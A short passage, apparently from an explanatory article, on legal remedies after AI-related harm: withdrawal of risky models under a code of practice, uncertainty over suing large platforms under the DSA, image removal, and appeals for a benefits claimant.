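Remedies come after harm has begun, but they can shorten it and give a company a reason to prevent further harm. Under the code, a provider that finds its model's risks unacceptable may have to restrict or withdraw it. This protects future victims, but neither this nor a fine compensates existing ones. Peers notes that the courts have yet to clarify whether individuals can sue the largest platforms for breaching the DSA. For the people in the photos, the most urgent remedy was removing the images, including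 from their direct web addresses. The benefits claimant needs a quick appeal and her money in the meantime. A complaint can also alert the office to other claims that the same officer has summarised, but this helps those claimants only if someone reopens their files too.
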